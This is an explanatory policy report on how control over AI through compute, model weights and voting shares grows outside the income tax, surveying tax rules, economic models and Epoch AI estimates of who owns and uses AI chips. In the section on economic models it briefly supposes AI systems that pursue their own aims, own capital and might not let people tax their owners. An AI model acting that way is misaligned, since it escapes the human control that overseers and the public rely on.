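# Limiting control over AI that income taxes do not reach: compute, model weights and shareholder votes

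## How control over AI can grow without taxable income

Control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the power to decide which AI systems a company builds, who may use them and on what terms. It depends on hardware, software and company law. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, measured in operations or chips. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights and enough compute can run the model, and everyone else can use it only if the holder agrees. Company law adds control rights, which are powers to decide what a company or an asset does through votes, board seats and vetoes. These differ from cash-flow rights, which are claims on a company's dividends and on its value in a sale. An ordinary share carries some of each, but a company can issue shares with many votes or none, so a person can hold most of the control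 rights with only a small part of the cash-flow rights.

In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, corporations owe the federal government 21% of their taxable profit, and individuals owe tax on wages, dividends and the gains they make when they sell assets. Holding chips, model weights or shareholder votes does not count as income, so a company or person can accumulate them for years while owing little tax. They can do this in four main ways: keeping shares instead of selling them, spending profits on more compute, running models in-house instead of selling access to them, and acquiring votes or vetoes. All four are legal, and Congress lets companies deduct equipment such as chips immediately in order to encourage investment.

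### Unsold shares

Suppose a founder's shares cost her almost nothing and are now worth $10 billion. She owes no tax on the gain yet because of the realisation rule, under which the state taxes a gain only when the owner sells or otherwise disposes of the asset. If she sells a tenth of her shares, she owes up to 23.8% of the proceeds in federal tax, or about $238 million, and the buyer gets the votes on those shares. If she sells nothing, she owes no tax and keeps all her votes. The rule therefore gives founders a reason to keep the shares that give them control.

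If the founder wants cash, she can borrow against her shares. The loan is not income because she has to pay it back. *Taxing “Borrow” in “Buy/Borrow/Die”* (Heath 2024) explains how this borrowing works with section 1014 of the US tax code, which resets the "basis" of her shares, the price from which the tax authority measures a gain, to their market value when she dies. Her heirs can sell the shares the next day, repay the loan and report no gain, so nobody ever pays income tax on the $10 billion.

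The federal estate tax separately taxes what people leave behind. A fortune of this size is far above the exemption, which was $12.9 million in 2023 (Farka 2026, *Taxing Wealth*), but the tax raises little from such people. In the research that Farka reviews, estate and gift taxes came to 0.6% of the economic income (a broader measure than taxable income) of the 400 richest Americans in 2018–2020. All their taxes together came to 23.8%, compared with 30.2% for the population as a whole.

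The role of borrowing is easy to overrate. *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'*, by Fox and Liscow, uses two decades of household data and finds that the richest 1% of Americans borrow only about 1 to 2% of their economic income each year, while their unrealised gains are 20 to 40 times larger than that borrowing. Most live on salaries, dividends and other taxable income, save a good part of it, and keep their shares. The paper also estimates that the income tax base already captures about 60% of this group's economic income. The top 1% is a far wider group than the founders of AI companies, but the finding is awkward for efforts to limit control. A tax on loans would reach few of the gains, because a founder who wants to keep her votes mostly needs only to hold on to her shares.

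Congress could instead tax gains every year. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, describe a bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would do this for traded stock. A founder might then have to sell shares to pay each year's tax. Whether she would lose any control depends on which shares she could sell.

### Profits spent on chips

A company can avoid showing a taxable profit by spending what it earns. Suppose it makes $10 billion in a year, after wages and electricity, and spends all of it on AI chips. Businesses ordinarily deduct the cost of equipment gradually, as it wears out, but US law now permits expensing, which means deducting the whole cost at once. According to Notice 2026-11 from the US tax authority (IRS, 2026), the tax law of July 2025 created a permanent 100% first-year deduction for "qualified property" that a business acquires and puts into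 service after 19 January 2025. Under the earlier law, the first-year share had dropped to 40% for most equipment put into service in 2025 and was still falling.

Qualified property generally includes tangible equipment with a tax life of 20 years or less, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Computers have a tax life of five years, so chips are well within that limit. PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout* reports that much data-centre equipment qualifies. The company in the example therefore deducts $10 billion from $10 billion and has no taxable profit.

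Expensing lets the company buy roughly a fifth more compute in the first year than it could if it had to spread the cost evenly over five years. With the cost spread out, it could deduct only a fifth of it in the first year, so it would have to keep back about $1.75 billion for the tax bill. Without borrowing, it could then afford about $8.25 billion of chips.

The company still owes tax on later profits, because it can deduct those chips only once. If it earns another $10 billion the next year and buys nothing, it owes the full $2.1 billion. Amazon, in its own defence, and the National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, argue that expensing changes when companies pay tax but does not reduce what they pay over the long run. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, accept this in theory but reply that a company that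 keeps buying can postpone the tax for a very long time, which is in effect an interest-free loan from the government. The two sides disagree about how long the delay lasts and what it is worth in revenue. The delay matters more for control over AI than either side allows, because the company has the chips from the first year and keeps them when the tax comes due.

Two other rules set limits. A company that spends more than it earns can carry the loss forward, but the loss can cancel at most 80% of taxable income in any later year. The biggest corporations also face a minimum tax of 15% on the profits they report to shareholders, which might have applied to the company in the example. Wamhoff and Gardner point out that Congress wrote exceptions to this tax that preserve expensing and other fast write-offs.

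A developer can also acquire model weights through deductible spending. The 2017 tax law required companies to spread their deductions for research costs over five years, and the 2025 law restored the immediate deduction. A developer can now deduct its researchers' pay at once and keep the model they produce. The model yields no taxable gain until the developer earns something from it.

Real companies' taxes are more complicated than those in the example. Wamhoff and Gardner calculate that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9% of their 2025 profits in federal income tax. Fast write-offs of equipment accounted for $15.3 billion of their tax savings, which totaled about $51 billion. The rest came mostly from research deductions they couldn't take in earlier years, research credits and deductions for stock options.

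Meta's tax rate of 2% for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor example of control over AI growing without taxable income. Gioino (2026), in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*, attributes most of the low rate to a single Treasury notice that eased the minimum tax, and calculates that the rate would otherwise have been about 17%. The tax rates companies publish in their accounts also include tax they expect to owe later, so expensing barely changes them.

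Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are likely to put more than $720 billion into capital investment in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Meta spent more cash in the third quarter than its business brought in, though it still had over $82 billion in reserve (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Congress could narrow this route by repealing expensing, which lets companies deduct investment costs immediately. Wamhoff and colleagues describe rules that would make companies deduct machinery for tax purposes at the pace they use in their accounts. Companies would then pay tax sooner, but they could still buy as many chips as they could afford.

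### Models that work for their owner

A laboratory that uses its own models for its own research books no revenue from that use, because it makes no sale. The amounts of AI used this way are now large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much the company's staff rely on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. At that rate, one researcher would use $600,000 of AI over 250 working days.

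Use has also grown quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an earlier report with the same main title, put median use at a little over $600 a day in mid-August, with each of the heaviest tenth of users above $7,000. The median then rose to $2,400 in about two months, which agrees with the trend that Emberson, writing for the research group Epoch AI, fitted to OpenAI's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

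If OpenAI had sold the same service to another laboratory, it would have had $2,400 of revenue, and any amount left after costs and losses would have been taxable profit. Because its own staff used the service, there was no sale. Tax systems treat homeowners in much the same way, since a family that lives in its own house pays no tax on the rent it saves. The $2,400 measures how much AI the researchers used, but it is not an estimate of lost tax. It is the list price for outside customers, which may be well above what the computing costs OpenAI, and a company that makes losses would owe no income tax on the sale anyway.

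In return, the company gets better AI. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's staff credited its coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

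An owner can also move compute between internal jobs at will. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the share of chips going to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. These decisions involved no customer, price or taxable event.

### Votes, vetoes and board seats

Control rights produce no income by themselves. A veto over the sale of a company pays no dividend, and a seat on its board pays only the director's fee. Selling a vote can produce a taxable gain, but an owner who wants to stay in control does not sell.

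A founder's share of the votes can be much larger than her share of the profits. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 10 of them, with ten votes each, and the public holds 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, and a claim on 10% of the dividends. The company then sells 100 new shares without votes to buy chips. Her claim on dividends halves to 5%, but she still has 53% of the votes and now controls a company with far more compute.

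In October 2026, Meta announced a new class of nonvoting stock. Its managers forecast that the company would need to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" for AI over several years. Gioino reports that the new shares would also let Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, raise cash without giving up control, including enough to pay a possible wealth tax in California. A tax on unsold shares would therefore not necessarily weaken founders' control, because a founder with nonvoting stock to sell can pay a large bill, become much poorer and still outvote everyone else.

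### Revenue, wealth gaps and control

Complaints about AI fortunes usually conflate the aims of raising revenue, narrowing gaps in wealth and limiting control. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* gives several examples from 2026. OpenAI warned in April that AI could leave both power and wealth more concentrated, and proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on the returns from AI and a four-day week. Elon Musk called for federal cheques to households, and Jeff Bezos for an end to income tax on the lower-earning half of the population. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favoured giving people a share of AI's productive power, which would at least spread the use of compute. The wealth fund might gain shareholder votes, depending on the shares it held. The other proposals would not change who controls the chips or the votes.

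In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz distinguish three aims of a tax: paying for public programmes, redistributing wealth and building public power over the economy. They want to achieve all three with an equity tax, which a company pays by issuing new shares to the state instead of paying cash. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill follows this model and would give a public fund a half stake in each of the largest AI companies, with seats on their boards. Bearer-Friend and Polcz fear that the voluntary scheme discussed by President Trump and Altman would more likely produce stakes without votes. The public could then receive the same dividends but have no say in what the companies do.

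Raising revenue, reducing private wealth and limiting control over AI are different aims, and a policy can achieve one without advancing the others. Fox and Liscow prefer higher rates on income that is already taxable, which they say would raise hundreds of billions of dollars, but this would not change who holds a majority of the votes at Meta. A government veto over the transfer of model weights would limit what the owners could do, even though it would raise no money and leave their wealth unchanged. The aims overlap because buying chips takes money, so a tax that must be paid in cash can slow those purchases. Economists have modelled which taxes have this effect. The instruments in the table act on control more directly.

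| Instrument | What it does | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Lets courts and regulators block mergers, ban conduct or break up a dominant firm | Market power |
| Structural separation | Bars a firm at one level of a supply chain from owning businesses at another | Joint ownership of, for example, chips, cloud services and models |
| Non-discrimination duty | Obliges a firm to serve all comers on equal terms, a long-standing duty of railways and telephone companies | Access to compute and models |
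| Golden share | Gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over named decisions, whatever the share's size | Control rights |
| Equity tax paid in stock | Makes a company issue new shares to the state | Cash-flow rights, and control rights if the shares carry votes |
| Share cap | Limits one holder's fraction of a total | Votes in a company, or all AI compute |
| Compute threshold | Attaches legal duties above a set amount of training compute, without forbidding anything by itself | Large training runs |
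| Compute cap | Sets a ceiling on what a training run, company or country may use or hold | Compute |
| Rules on model weights | Tell a developer to guard, share or withhold the weights | Who can run a model |

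## Economic models of what taxes reach and what they miss

Economists who model taxes on AI mostly study how governments can raise and distribute money once machines do most of the work. Shareholder votes and model weights hardly appear in their models. The models are still relevant to control, because each one makes an assumption about who owns the capital and shows how a tax affects that ownership.

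### Two stages of a shrinking tax base

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the future into two stages. In stage 1, AI and robots take over most human labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In stage 2, autonomous systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which outperform people at most economically valuable work, also use much of the output, for example to build more data centres.

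Governments today rely heavily on taxing wages. Let α be the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and let ε measure how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. Korinek and Lockwood show that a tax on wages can raise at most this fraction of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

When ε is 0.5, the ceiling is half of output if capital gets a third of income, roughly as it does now. The ceiling drops below 10% of output if capital gets 90% of income, and falls toward zero as capital's share approaches 100%.

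They would therefore rely on consumption taxes in stage 1. An owner of capital pays the tax when she spends her wealth, and a constant rate does not discourage saving, because it takes the same share of spending now and later. In a model without labour, a very high consumption tax makes people's consumption nearly equal if the revenue is paid back to everyone in equal amounts. But the tax does not reach money that owners reinvest. A founder who lives modestly and puts all her profits into chips pays very little tax, however much compute she accumulates.

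Stage 2 can begin with a small group that Korinek and Lockwood describe, who own the AI industry, already have nearly everything they want to buy and reinvest almost all their returns. It can also begin with AI systems that pursue their own aims. In either case, little of the output becomes human consumption, and the government has to tax capital directly.

In this model, choosing the tax rate is like deciding how much to cut from a growing tree. An AI entity owns all the capital, spends a fixed fraction on its own goals and reinvests the rest. Each year the government takes a fraction τ of what the entity would reinvest and gives it to people to consume. A higher τ gives people more this year but slows the growth of the capital they can draw on later. The best rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people put on welfare a year from now compared with welfare today. Economists commonly put β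 at about 0.96, so the tax is about 4%, the rate at which people discount the future. If people are less willing to shift consumption between years, and capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%.

At that same growth rate, a 4% tax would still leave the AI entity's capital growing by about 15% a year. Korinek and Lockwood choose the rate so that the capital keeps growing, because a larger stock yields more tax revenue. They analyse taxes only as a way to raise revenue, not to steer behaviour, so 4% is not an estimate of the tax that would limit anyone's power.

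They also assume that the government can collect the taxes. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, expects little trouble as long as people are in charge of AI, since most countries already tax dividends and profits. He also thinks such taxes help make an economic system legitimate. He asks why the AI would allow people to tax its owners if people are not in charge.

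### Normal returns and rents

A normal return is the minimum an investor needs to make an investment, given its risk. Anything above that is rent. If a company considering a $10 billion data centre could earn 8% a year on other projects of similar risk, its normal return is $800 million a year. If the data centre would earn $2 billion a year, perhaps because the company has a model that nobody can copy, the other $1.2 billion is rent. A tax of half the rent leaves the company with $1.4 billion, so it still builds. But a tax on the normal return can stop projects that would otherwise have only just earned that return.

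Economists therefore favor taxing rents heavily where they can identify them. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, accept that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it, but warn that such windfalls are hard to capture. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that existing taxes on profits and capital income already reach the exceptional returns AI might bring. Expensing fits this view because, in theory, a profit tax with full expensing and no interest deduction falls only on rents.

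Economists favour a rent tax because it leaves a company's decisions unchanged, but this also makes it a weak limit on control. Even if the government took nearly all the rent, the company in the example would build the same data centre, train the same model and make the same decisions about who may use it. Faivre and Cen (2026), who favour taxes on AI, acknowledge a related limit in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*: a tax puts a price on conduct but does not forbid it, so a firm may treat the tax as a fee and carry on.

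In practice, a rent tax can still slow a company down. The theory assumes that anyone with a worthwhile project can find the money for it, but a company that pays for chips out of its own profits has less to spend after tax. A large company that can easily borrow or sell new shares could replace the lost money. A smaller laboratory might not be able to, and the tax would then widen the gap between them.

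### Who ends up owning the capital

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares taxes in a model of 2,000 households over 600 periods, as the share of tasks done by capital rises from half to about 95%. Some households persistently earn higher returns than others, so wealth concentrates. The model records every payment as someone else's receipt, so money cannot appear from nowhere. Households respond to a wealth tax by hiding assets or moving them abroad, and Wossnig bases the size of this response on studies of real wealth taxes.

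The simulation measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and 1 if one household has everything. Without taxes, the coefficient settles at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a universal basic income, an equal cash payment to everyone, lowers it only to 0.58. Taxing wealth itself lowers it much more, to about 0.15 with a wealth tax and about 0.17 with a progressive wealth tax.

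In the model, a wealth tax of just 1% brings the Gini down to 0.19, which is a suspiciously large effect. Wossnig gives two reasons for caution. The model's wealth tax moves shares to the state at book value, with no fall in price and no trouble finding buyers, so the results are an upper bound on what a real tax could do. The contrast between stock and flow taxes is also "partly a property of how this engine is built". A wealth tax plausibly does lower the Gini more than an income tax, which leaves shares where they are, but the model's numbers are not reliable estimates of what Congress could achieve.

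The Gini also covers only households. In the runs where taxes cover spending, the state uses its surpluses to build up a majority stake in the economy's capital. Household inequality can therefore fall while ownership becomes concentrated in the state. The model does not include shareholder votes, so it cannot show who would run the companies.

In another version of the model, a foreign company owns the AI and collects rent from the country that uses it. The company's share of the country's capital climbs towards 70% if it reinvests the rent there, and falls to zero if it takes all the rent home. Competition from models with openly available weights curbs this foreign ownership much as a tax does, but leaves no rent to tax. A policy of encouraging such competition would therefore look like a failure if judged by revenue alone, so Wossnig advises governments to watch ownership as well.

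Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion with algebra. Once machines can do all essential work, they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital such as compute and robots. If the government taxes that income at a rate τ and shares the proceeds equally, the variance of people's incomes is proportional to (1 − τ)², so a 90% tax reduces it to a hundredth of its untaxed level. The variance of ownership does not depend on τ, so a few people would still own the capital even at a rate close to 100%.

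Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, which gives each person a claim on capital that they cannot sell or accumulate. They suspect that owners who were merely taxed would evade the tax, move capital abroad and lobby to keep payments to the public small. But they define the claim as a right to a share of capital income, so the scheme would spread control only if votes came with it.

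In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell is concerned with the distribution of power as well as income. He argues that capital accumulation tended to limit itself in the past because extra tools were of little use without extra workers to use them. As tools per worker increased, returns to the tools' owners fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the tools, this limit disappears. Nearly all income then goes to capital, and nearly all capital eventually belongs to those who started out richest, saved the most and invested for long-run growth.

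Trammell agrees with Korinek and Lockwood that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, is efficient in a fully automated economy. But he points out that capital still becomes completely concentrated under this tax. People who care only about consumption can accept this, but he thinks those who want to keep what he calls "real power" widely spread have to redistribute capital itself. He proposes a steeply progressive tax on capital, extra taxes on large inheritances and perhaps a minimum rate of spending, like the 5% of assets that US foundations must spend each year.

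Such a tax would be hard to sustain in one country. An investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries, and reinvests all her returns in the one with the lower tax, would take most of a decade to hold twice as much there as in the other if capital earns 5% a year, but no more than a year if it earns 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, also argues that when capital can move or multiply so easily, a tax on it falls on workers through lower wages. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but much weaker in the economy Trammell describes, where wages are a tiny part of income.

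### A uniform tax on compute

A government could also tax compute by charging for each chip a company owns or each operation it runs. Korinek and Lockwood class a tax on chips as a tax on capital and would mostly leave it until stage 2. Albrecht opposes it altogether because compute is used in drug discovery, weather forecasts and fraud detection, so the tax would raise costs throughout the supply chain. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count a chip that renders a video game. Michel adds that the tax base is too small, since even a tax that took all of next year's AI spending, $1.4 trillion in one optimistic forecast, would not cover the federal deficit.

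Low revenue is not an objection to a compute tax if its purpose is to reduce compute. Gordon and Patel note that a tax on AI can slow AI down or raise a lot of money, but can't do much of both. The economist Simon Johnson supports a compute tax because it could slow automation. The risk that chips move abroad matters for both purposes, since a company that moves its data centres from Virginia to the Gulf pays less tax and still controls them.

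Technical progress also weakens a compute tax. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce), gives the example of a company that learns to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half the compute. Its compute tax halves, although it has as much AI as before. A tax on tokens avoids this problem, but it would miss models that owners use themselves if it applied only to tokens that companies sell.

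Even a compute tax that nobody escapes may leave concentration unchanged. Suppose three firms have 50, 30 and 20 units of compute, and a tax at the same rate on every unit leads each firm to cut its holdings by a tenth. They then have 45, 27 and 18 units, which are still 50%, 30% and 20% of the new total of 90.

The example assumes that all the firms respond to the higher price in the same proportion. If the largest is richer or values compute more, it might cut by only 5% while the others cut by 15%. It would then have 47.5 of the remaining 90 units, or nearly 53%. A uniform tax can therefore increase concentration, though it could also reduce it if the largest firm had more idle chips to give up. The reduction in total compute helps if the worry is how powerful a system any firm can train, but it does little if the worry is one firm's lead over the rest.

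### Progressive taxes, caps and shares

Other rules act specifically on the largest firm. The table applies them to the same three firms. The responses it shows to the taxes and permits are examples, since firms could respond differently.

| Rule | Units afterwards | Total | Largest firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50, 30, 20 | 100 | 50% |
| Uniform tax, and each firm cuts a tenth | 45, 27, 18 | 90 | 50% |
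| Tax only on units above 40, and the largest firm gives up ten | 40, 30, 20 | 90 | 44% |
| Compute cap of 40 units per firm | 40, 30, 20 | 90 | 44% |
| 90 tradable permits, and the largest firm buys 54 | 54, 22, 14 | 90 | 60% |
| Share cap of 40%, and the largest firm sells ten units to the smallest | 40, 30, 30 | 100 | 40% |

Tradable permits cap the total number of computing operations and let firms bid for shares of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proves that such a system reduces the number of operations companies use in a model where they act rationally. But a cap on the total does not limit any one firm's share, so the richest firm may buy permits for more operations than it used before.

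The progressive tax and the cap of 40 units per firm give the same result in the table, but only because the government guessed correctly how the largest firm would respond to the tax. Suppose the government believes that each of the firm's last ten units is worth $0.8 billion a year to the firm, and charges $1 billion a year for each unit above 40. If the units are actually worth $1.5 billion each, the firm pays $10 billion a year and keeps all 50. A cap would bring the firm down to 40 whatever the units are worth, assuming that regulators can count them. But at $1.5 billion each, the cap would destroy $15 billion of value a year instead of the $8 billion the government expected.

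The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse in his article *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Let c be the rate at which each further cut becomes more costly, and b the rate at which each further cut becomes less beneficial. If the government is unsure of the costs, with a variance of σ², the advantage of a tax over a quantity limit is:

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

The tax is better when c is larger than b, and the limit is better when b is larger than c. Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter more but does not change which is better.

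For compute, b is large if the danger rises steeply once a company passes a certain size. Trammell mentions that the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and be able to threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. If a company could gain a similar lead, exceeding the target by a few units of compute could be disastrous, and a cap would be safer than a tax. If each extra unit adds about the same small amount of harm, a tax is better, because a badly chosen cap could block valuable research for little benefit. None of these models estimates how the danger rises with compute, so Weitzman's rule does not settle whether a cap or a tax is better.

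Unlike Weitzman's rule, which concerns the amount of something, a share cap concerns who holds it. If the largest firm held 50 of 100 units of compute and the cap were 40%, it could comply by selling ten units to a rival, which would leave the total at 100. If it switched chips off instead, it would have to shrink to about 33 units, because each unit it gave up would also reduce the total. It could grow again as soon as its rivals did. A 40% cap therefore guarantees that at least three firms hold compute, but it doesn't limit how large they can all grow together.

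A firm could get around a progressive tax or a cap by dividing its holdings among several companies. If the threshold were 40 units, a firm with 50 could put 25 in each of two companies and stay below it. Either rule works only if the government counts everything under common control as one holding.

### How a wealth tax can dilute control

Taxes have practical advantages over new kinds of regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to assess and audit taxes, that the revenue can pay for AI oversight, and that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority. A wealth tax can also directly weaken owners' control if they have to sell shares to pay it.

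Frøseth (2026), in *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation*, derives the effect. An investor who starts with N₀ shares and sells some each year to pay a wealth tax at a rate τ has N₀(1 − τ)ⁿ shares after n years. The share price does not appear in the formula because a higher price raises the tax and the proceeds from each share sold by the same proportion. A founder with 60% of a company in which every share has one vote, paying a 2% tax this way, would lose her majority in the tenth year, even if a rising share price had made her far richer. The votes would go to whoever bought her shares. If the tax were paid in stock instead, they would go to the state, provided the stock carried votes.

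Frøseth derives this result from a model, not from data on what founders have done. The model assumes that the tax covers all assets at market value and that the investor spends her dividends and pays the tax by selling shares. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) discusses a proposal for a 2% minimum tax on fortunes above about $1 billion, which would affect some 3,000 people, many of them with controlling stakes. They might pay it from dividends, by borrowing or by selling other assets. A founder whose shares pay a 2% dividend could cover a 2% tax without selling any, and one with nonvoting stock could sell that first.

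Owners can also leave the country. In the research Wossnig draws on, each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of top wealth-holders by about 2%. According to *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026), which models the Scandinavian debate, an owner who emigrates typically keeps the economic stake but has no operating role, so the same people go on running the company and deciding on investment and hiring.

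A wealth tax at a single rate may help firms with market power. Suppose two owners each start with $100 million, and one earns 20% from a dominant firm while the other earns 5% in a competitive market. After a year and a 2% wealth tax, they have $117.6 million and $102.9 million. The first owner is 14% ahead, the same lead as without the tax. A 40% tax on their gains would instead reduce that lead to 9%. *Heterogeneous Returns and Wealth Tax Neutrality* (2026) warns that if high returns come from market power rather than skill, a uniform wealth tax can channel capital towards dominant firms and concentrate economic power. It suggests different rates for different sectors, or a wealth tax combined with competition policy or taxes on excess profits.

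## Measurements of who controls compute, model weights and votes

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to disclose how many votes their founders hold, but no comparable rule makes them publish how many AI chips they have or describe their unreleased models. Figures for votes therefore come from company filings and are close to exact, while figures for compute and models are mostly outsiders' estimates.

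### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A 40% cap on any one company's share of the world's compute, like the one in the example of three firms, would therefore not have required any company to give up chips.

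Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia's sales are the hardest to divide because it makes most of the world's AI chips and does not publish its customers' orders. Nvidia has told investors that its five largest customers account for a little over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that revenue among the five using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's spending on equipment. For example, it raised Meta's share of those sales from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

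Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on the maximum number of simple operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s. Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. Epoch acknowledges that the conversion is approximate, because chips also differ in memory and software.

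Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes other sources of error. Epoch assigns ownership informally, so it may credit a technology company with a data centre that outside investors partly own. It also counts most chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. The figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, which may be numerous but are unlikely to close much of the gap with the American companies. One very uncertain estimate is that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, while Chinese companies openly own about a million H100 equivalents. Epoch has also estimated the five American companies' share at about two-thirds instead of 71%. Errors of this size would still leave Google first and China far behind.

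The age of the figures is a bigger problem, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is two-fifths of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025, though some of the chips may have gone to other buyers.

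### Renting compute and deciding what runs on it

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own a lot but use much of it for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements and posts to show people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much compute five leading laboratories use for research, training and running their models.

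| Laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
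| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI probably used the most compute, although it owned almost none. The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch estimates the number of chips from that capacity, using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling and the power each needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure, 1.64 million H100 equivalents.

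Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it depends on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. That fits poorly with reported spending, since Anthropic spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or may pay less for its chips.

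A company that rents chips normally decides what to run on them during the contract, but the owner can decide whether to renew it. The owner and the renter sometimes compete. SpaceX rents all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that had served xAI's own models, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and Anthropic is also renting part of Colossus 2. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), the contract is worth $1.25 billion a month. Google also supplies Anthropic with compute while competing with it.

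Colossus 1 counts as SpaceX's compute in statistics on ownership and as Anthropic's in statistics on use. Use better indicates who can train a stronger model in the next few months, but ownership matters more when asking who could deprive a rival of compute once a contract ends.

It is harder to decide which compute to count as a laboratory's when a cloud company runs the laboratory's model for its own customers. The laboratory may earn revenue from those chips but be unable to switch them to research. Epoch counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but tries to leave it out for OpenAI, which does not. Including or excluding this compute can change a laboratory's total by 10 to 25%.

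The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% between them. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies' share could rise from 20% to about 80% within five years if their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled. Epoch does not expect such growth to continue indefinitely. Once the laboratories used most of the existing supply, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI equipment each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

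### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists and regulators often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The agencies use this threshold to screen mergers, and courts apply other tests to decide whether a company is a monopolist.

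Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Their part of the index is:

29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

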